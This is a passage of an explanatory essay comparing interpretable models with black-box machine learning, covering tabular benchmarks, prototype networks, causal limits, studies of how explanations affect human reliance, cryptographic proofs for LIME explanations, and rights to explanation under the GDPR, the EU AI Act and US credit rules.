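| 51 data sets, default settings (Elo) | 1202 | 1206 |
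| 51 data sets, tuned and combined (Elo) | 1292 | 1532 |
| 24 real data sets (mean AUC) | 0.9080 | 0.9094 |

With default settings, LightGBM and the EBM are level in Elo rating. After tuning, and after combining several versions of each model, LightGBM leads by 240 points and is expected to win about 80% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that careful tuning closes the gap. But Elo ratings are based on wins, regardless of their size. In the AUC comparison, which used other data, the average difference was only 0.0014, or 14 more correctly ranked pairs in every 10,000. On 16 artificial data sets in the same study, the EBM was slightly ahead.

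An average can hide large losses on particular data sets, especially for the simplest models. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression and decision trees came close to XGBoost, another tree ensemble, on some of seven data sets and fell far behind on others. On one, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper's proposed neural network, which it classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.878. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed in much older work that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a public collection of data sets. The remaining gap could be acceptable for many purposes.

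It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model to try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no predictions, they found no stable ranking, and a data set's characteristics gave little guidance on which method to use. Methods that explicitly search for small models also took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". Rudin accepts the longer training time, arguing that in high-stakes work a flawed model costs more than the analyst's and the computer's time.

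The strongest black boxes have moved ahead of LightGBM. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version of the TabArena ranking in which the top rating is 1,957 and LightGBM's is about 1,410. The leaders include tabular foundation models, which developers train on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. To predict a new case, such a model reads the case together with labelled examples from the same data set, and its weights don't change. The full computation behind one borrower's score would therefore include the files of many other borrowers. On tables, then, an interpretable model is often nearly as accurate as boosted trees, but an organisation has to measure the difference on its own data, and the best available competitor keeps changing.

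### Images and text

Rudin's claim is weakest for raw data such as images, sound and text. She accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech, and that a short list of pixels would be meaningless as an explanation. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), she and her co-authors still extend the claim to computer vision, and say that many techniques make networks substantially more interpretable without a loss of accuracy. But a person may still be unable to work through a more interpretable network by hand, as the network for classifying birds will show. For text, Rudin gives no comparable example of an interpretable model that performs as well as a neural network.

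### Large models and the explanation step

The benchmark results also strengthen Lipton's objection that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because any of them can grow too large to follow. On the 24 real data sets, the EBMs that nearly matched LightGBM averaged 2,278 components each, too many for a person to hold in mind. The study's own compact models, with roughly 100 components, trailed the leading models by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of AUC across all 40 data sets.

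Rudin can answer that a person can check one prediction without reading the whole model. Checking a prediction from an EBM with 20 features and no pair terms takes only 20 look-ups and a sum, however detailed its curves are. This derivation is short, but it may not be helpful. If all 20 numbers are small and several cancel, the complete calculation gives the applicant no obvious reason for her score.

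Someone will then want to shorten the list of 20 contributions, perhaps to the three largest. The explanator, an extra component that Burkart and Huber require even for interpretable models, can go wrong at this step. The full list reports the computation exactly, but the short one leaves out the other 17 contributions, and a different applicant with the same three could get the opposite decision. A transparent model can therefore come with an incomplete explanation, although anyone with access to the model can find out what is missing.

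### Prototype networks

The bird-classifying network that Rudin calls "This looks like that" is the hardest case to classify. During training, it picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the typical head of a blue jay. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, describe how such a network classifies a new image:

1. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each region of the image into a list of numbers.
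2. The network compares every region with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
3. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

In their worked example, the network has five prototypes and must decide whether a photograph shows an emperor penguin or a royal penguin:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
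|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor's score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47, and the royal's is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts the royal penguin. Rudin counts the similarities and weights as a real explanation because the network uses exactly these numbers to reach its answer. She also reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from.

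However, these networks usually show only a fixed number of the most similar prototypes. If they show only one, the explanation here is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. Soria and colleagues consider a second image with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal's beak is still the closest match, so the explanation is the same, but the answer changes from royal to emperor because the emperor now scores 137 and the royal 115. The explanation leaves out the emperor's beak and neck patch, which decide the second case.

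Showing one more prototype would be enough to prove the original answer. Suppose the user learns that the royal's beak scored 8, the emperor's neck patch scored 3, and no other prototype scored more than 3. If similarities can't be negative, the emperor's score is at most 30 + 30 + 21 = 81, and when it is 81, the royal's is at least 15 + 80 = 95. Lower similarities for the other emperor features only widen the gap. The neck patch is evidence against the network's answer, but the proof depends on it because its score limits how much other evidence against the answer there could be.

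Soria and colleagues propose finding such conditions automatically. They adapt the idea of a sufficient set from pixels to similarities and use geometry instead of a solver. If a region is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 10 from a second, the region must be at least 8 from the second. One known similarity can therefore limit the possible values of many others.

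Even the complete list of similarities is a derivation of only the last part of the computation. The encoder that produces the numbers may have millions of weights, and a person can't follow how it turns a photograph into a similarity of 8. Soria and colleagues added the names in the table to make the example readable, and the network neither receives nor produces them. A person who sees two matching beaks may assume that the network compared their shape, when it could have responded to colour or to the blur behind them. Prototype networks are more transparent than the black boxes they replace, but Rudin's description of the prototypes as the model's actual computation is true only of the steps after the encoder.

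### From the model to the world

A derivation shows what a model predicts, but not that the prediction is right or that the model's features cause the outcome. Lipton gives the example, from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, of a pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk. A scoring system for the risk of death might give 3 points for being over 65, 2 for low blood pressure and −1 for asthma. A 70-year-old with asthma and normal blood pressure would score 3 − 1 = 2, which a doctor could check in seconds. The −1 would even agree with the hospital's records, but that wouldn't show that asthma lowers the risk of death.

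The scoring system gives asthma a −1 because more aggressive treatment had lowered these patients' risk, not because asthma protects people. The system doesn't record that treatment. Its interpretable form makes the −1 easy to notice, which is an advantage over a black box, but the doctor still has to know enough medicine to see that something is wrong with it.

Oh and Jin explain why greater accuracy would not solve this problem. They write about post-hoc explanations of opaque models, but their reasoning also applies to interpretable models, whose explanations can be perfectly faithful. In one of their cases, networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that show the left and right sides of an image, because the positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, which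 exposed the fault.

Testing a model on data from elsewhere can't expose a misleading feature that accompanies the illness everywhere. Suppose technicians always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on position and one that relies on signs of the disease will make the same predictions on every available X-ray. To tell them apart, someone would have to find or create an exception, such as a ward where every patient lies in the same position. Knowing which exception to look for requires medical knowledge that neither model provides.

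A model can be right about every possible input and still not work the way the world does. Suppose the four rows of the running example are measurements of a physical process that follows the formula g = −1/2 + (3/2)x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Feature 2 then raises the reading by 2, and its interaction with feature 1 lowers it by 2. The regression tree predicts all four readings correctly, and its derivation for row 4 is complete but includes neither effect. The tree and the formula are equally accurate and open to inspection, so only an experiment on the process could show which of them matches it.

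An analyst can build causal knowledge into a model, for example by allowing only relationships that medical research supports. An explanation of that model may then describe both the model and the illness. As Oh and Jin point out, though, the analyst supplied this knowledge as an assumption rather than learning it from the model.

Rudin describes recidivism models as purely predictive and says that the importance of a variable in them does not reflect a causal relationship. Rule 2 fully explains the prediction about the 22-year-old woman, but it doesn't show whether people with two prior offences are arrested more often because of what they do or because the police watch them more closely. A judge would need to know this to decide what might keep her from being arrested again.

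## How plausible explanations mislead and what the law requires

A judge who can read a model's rules still has to decide when to follow its predictions. Whether an explanation improves decisions depends on how people use it, which researchers can test by experiment.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people tasks from three data sets, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. In some conditions, participants also saw an explanation of the advice. The researchers tested for what they call complementary performance, in which a person and a system together are more accurate than either alone. The advice led to complementary performance, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

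Some invented numbers show how acceptance can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the system gives the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 74 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 12 |
| Right answers by the person (out of 100) | 82 | 82 |

The explanations persuade the person to accept four more pieces of advice, two right and two wrong, so the gain and the loss cancel.

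According to Bansal and colleagues, earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the system alone outperformed both the person and the best team. If a system is right 95% of the time and people reject some of its good advice, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will tend to raise their accuracy. Even an explanation with no true content could do this. A gain under those conditions therefore doesn't show that people used the explanations to tell good advice from bad.

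In the experiment with wolves and huskies, by contrast, LIME's explanations made students less likely to trust a bad classifier. But those students were judging the classifier as a whole, and anyone can recognise snow in a highlighted patch. Explanations seem most likely to help when readers can see the fault in them without already knowing the right answer.

Training in machine learning does not reliably protect people from misreading explanations. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used SHAP and additive-model plots, and two reviews describe similar research. One of them, *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023), reports a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists trusted explanations too much, especially those from widely used tools. They tended to take SHAP's charts at face value. The review adds that people who have spent a long time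 building a model may more readily accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs about it. Lipton warned about explanations that please their readers, who in this case are the model's own developers.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) likewise reports that data scientists misuse SHAP and rely on it too heavily. It also cites evidence that people who receive algorithmic advice often do worse than both unassisted people and the algorithm. In Bansal and colleagues' study, however, people who received such advice did better than both.

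### Transparent models and their mistakes

These problems may also affect interpretable models, not only explanations of black boxes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports preregistered, randomized experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of input features and in whether their workings were visible.

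Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's sizable mistakes than people who couldn't see its workings. The researchers tentatively suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

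A person can check a model's arithmetic without noticing that its answer is unreasonable. Suppose a credit score equals income in thousands of dollars minus ten times the number of late payments. If a clerk types 400 instead of 40 for an applicant with two late payments, a loan officer can confirm that 400 − 20 = 380 without asking whether the applicant earns $400,000. An officer who sees only the score may be more surprised by it.

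This is a serious objection to the assumption that people will catch a model's errors because they can read the model. It does not support using black boxes with post-hoc explanations, because the comparison was with models whose workings were hidden and came with no such explanations. Some of Rudin's reasons for using interpretable models also still hold. The engineers who improved the predictions for New York's electrical grid were studying the model and its data, not deciding whether to follow a prediction. A defence lawyer can use a published rule to contest a decision even if most judges would have missed the problem. But Lipton's demand for evidence that an explanation achieves its purpose applies to interpretable models too.

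### What the recipient can check

A loan applicant usually receives one decision and one explanation. She can check whether the lender has her data right and whether the explanation contradicts the decision. Even if the two are consistent, she cannot tell whether the explanation accurately describes the model.

For example, the four-row model f and the model k, which has the same SHAP scores, both return 1 for a customer whose features are (1,1). If the company tells her that feature 1 alone guaranteed the result, that is true of f but false of k. She would need access to the model or to another customer's result to find out which one the company uses.

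Other people's results can expose a false explanation. If a company says that feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, a single customer with feature 1 and a different output proves the explanation false. A long list of customers with no such exception supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the exception may be someone who hasn't applied yet. An organisation can design its explanations to hide what its model relies on.

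### Proofs that a program computed the explanation

Cryptography offers a way to check part of an explanation while the model stays secret. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a procedure for explanations from LIME. Applied to a lender, it works as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to some random numbers. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it fixes the contents without revealing them.
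2. The settings for LIME are public, including the method of sampling, the type of kernel and the penalty on large coefficients. The model's architecture is public too.
3. For an applicant's input x, the lender runs the model to get the output o. It also uses the committed random numbers to make altered copies of x, and runs the model on those.
4. The lender fits LIME's linear surrogate to the results, which gives the explanation e.
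5. The applicant receives o, e and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets her confirm a statement without learning the secrets behind it. The statement is that the committed weights give o for x and that e is a valid LIME explanation under the public settings.

The proof has to establish that the surrogate's coefficients w are close to the best possible ones. LIME chooses w to minimise a quantity P(w), made up of the weighted errors and the penalty. A related "dual" problem supplies a number D(v), for any feasible solution v, that can't exceed the true minimum P*. So

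D(v) ≤ P* ≤ P(w)

If P(w) − D(v) is at most ε, then P(w) is within ε of the minimum, so the proof can cover a comparison of two numbers instead of retracing the search for w.

If the cryptography is sound, the lender can't decide with one model and explain with another, draw new samples until the coefficients look better, or make the coefficients up. This protects people who can't inspect the model. But the proof shows only that the lender followed the procedure, and the procedure may give a misleading answer. In the four-row example, LIME can give a coefficient of zero to the one feature that guarantees the output, and a proof that the lender computed that coefficient correctly would still be valid. The proof would be a derivation of the explanation, but the applicant would still have no derivation of her result from her features.

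The same technique should work better for a counterfactual explanation, which is only a claim that the model returns a certain output for a changed input. A proof that the committed weights give that output would prove the explanation true.

### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* observed in 2022 that nearly all proposed legislation on AI required interpretability, even though the term has no agreed meaning. In Europe, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

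The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which suggested that her credit standing was very good.

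The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual assessment had treated CK as unable to afford €10 a month. Unlike most false explanations, hers contradicted the decision, so she had reason to doubt it. She would have had much less reason if the company had given her a low score and a plausible explanation based on her address.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated for other people by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information by checking whether their results contradicted it.

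The Court of Justice took a different approach. It noted that the word for "meaningful" varies between language versions of the GDPR, with some stressing usefulness or relevance and others importance, and treated these senses as complementary. It concluded that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible.

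Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to pass this test. The Court reasons from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. A company has to make clear which personal data it used, even if its calculations are complicated.

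The Court reads the GDPR as requiring an account that is both intelligible and faithful. A trace of a neural network's multiplications would be faithful, but people couldn't understand it. A surrogate that predicts the right score from features the model never used would not describe the principles "actually applied", even if it were easy to understand. A short derivation, such as the rule in Rudin's rule list that decided a case, would probably satisfy both requirements. The Court doesn't discuss LIME, SHAP or any other particular method, so it leaves open how accurate an approximation has to be.

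The Court suggests that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation. But a single counterfactual includes only the features it changes, and the Court also wants people to understand which of their data the company used. Telling CK only that a higher income would have changed the result might therefore not be enough.

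The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to check its accuracy. The Court did not require this in its answer. It said only that a different part of Article 15 lets people check that their personal data are correct, which is separate from whether the explanation is true of the model. CK can therefore demand a faithful explanation but may not get the means to test it.

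Authorities and courts are better placed than the individual to check an explanation because they can examine information the company wants to protect. A company that claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the individual may see. The Court held that Austria could not apply a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Whether an authority or court can tell if the explanation is faithful depends on its expertise and the tests it runs.

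The GDPR may change. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that a draft regulation amending the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The system must be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The right does not cover the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

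Article 86 covers any decision that an organisation takes on the basis of the system's output, so it can apply even when a human official makes the final choice. In this respect it is broader than the GDPR right, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

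The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but it is uncertain how far people can rely on it before December 2027. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so its date did not change. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could argue that no system in Annex III counts as high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result.

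The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the exemption for older systems extends to Article 86, a bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged may not owe its customers an explanation under the Act, although the GDPR may still require one.

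The word "clear" requires an intelligible account, but it is less certain whether Article 86 also requires one that is faithful to the model. The article requires information about the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a false statement about either could hardly be meaningful. But a bank might truthfully say that a low credit score was the main reason for a refusal without saying how the model produced it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. That purpose would favour the more demanding reading, as it did in the Court's interpretation of the GDPR.

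### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law imposes a narrower duty that applies whether or not a lender uses AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit or take certain other adverse actions. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", as quoted in a law firm's summary, WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*.

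In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that lenders using black-box models must still accurately disclose the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, however complex the model is. Cooley's *CFPB warns complex consumer credit decision models may violate ECOA* (2022) reports that, under the circular, a lender breaks the law if it uses a model for which it can't state specific reasons. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick a reason from the official forms' checklist of sample reasons if it did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused the application.

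The CFPB has since withdrawn its guidance on this subject. Its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for the 2022 circular. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the agency withdrew several items on AI and credit denials, and that it might reissue some of the withdrawn guidance later. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's stated interpretation but did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so a lender using a black-box model can't treat it as permission to stop giving specific reasons.

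These rules mainly require a faithful account. A notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal, which excludes a plausible reason that played no part in it. Specific reasons make the notice somewhat easier to understand, but a short list need not show how the reasons combined or what the applicant could change.

Faithfulness is also harder to define for a list of principal reasons than for a single rule. Suppose the lender with the simple credit score refuses an applicant who earns $40,000 and has two late payments. Compared with the average applicant, who earns $45,000 and has 0.5 late payments, she loses 5 points for income and 15 for late payments. Compared with the average approved applicant, who earns $60,000 and has 0.4 late payments, she loses 20 points for income and 16 for late payments. The main reason for the refusal is late payments in the first comparison and income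 in the second, though the model is the same and the arithmetic is correct in both. This lender could report both reasons, but a lender whose model uses 50 features has to choose a comparison before it can identify the principal ones.
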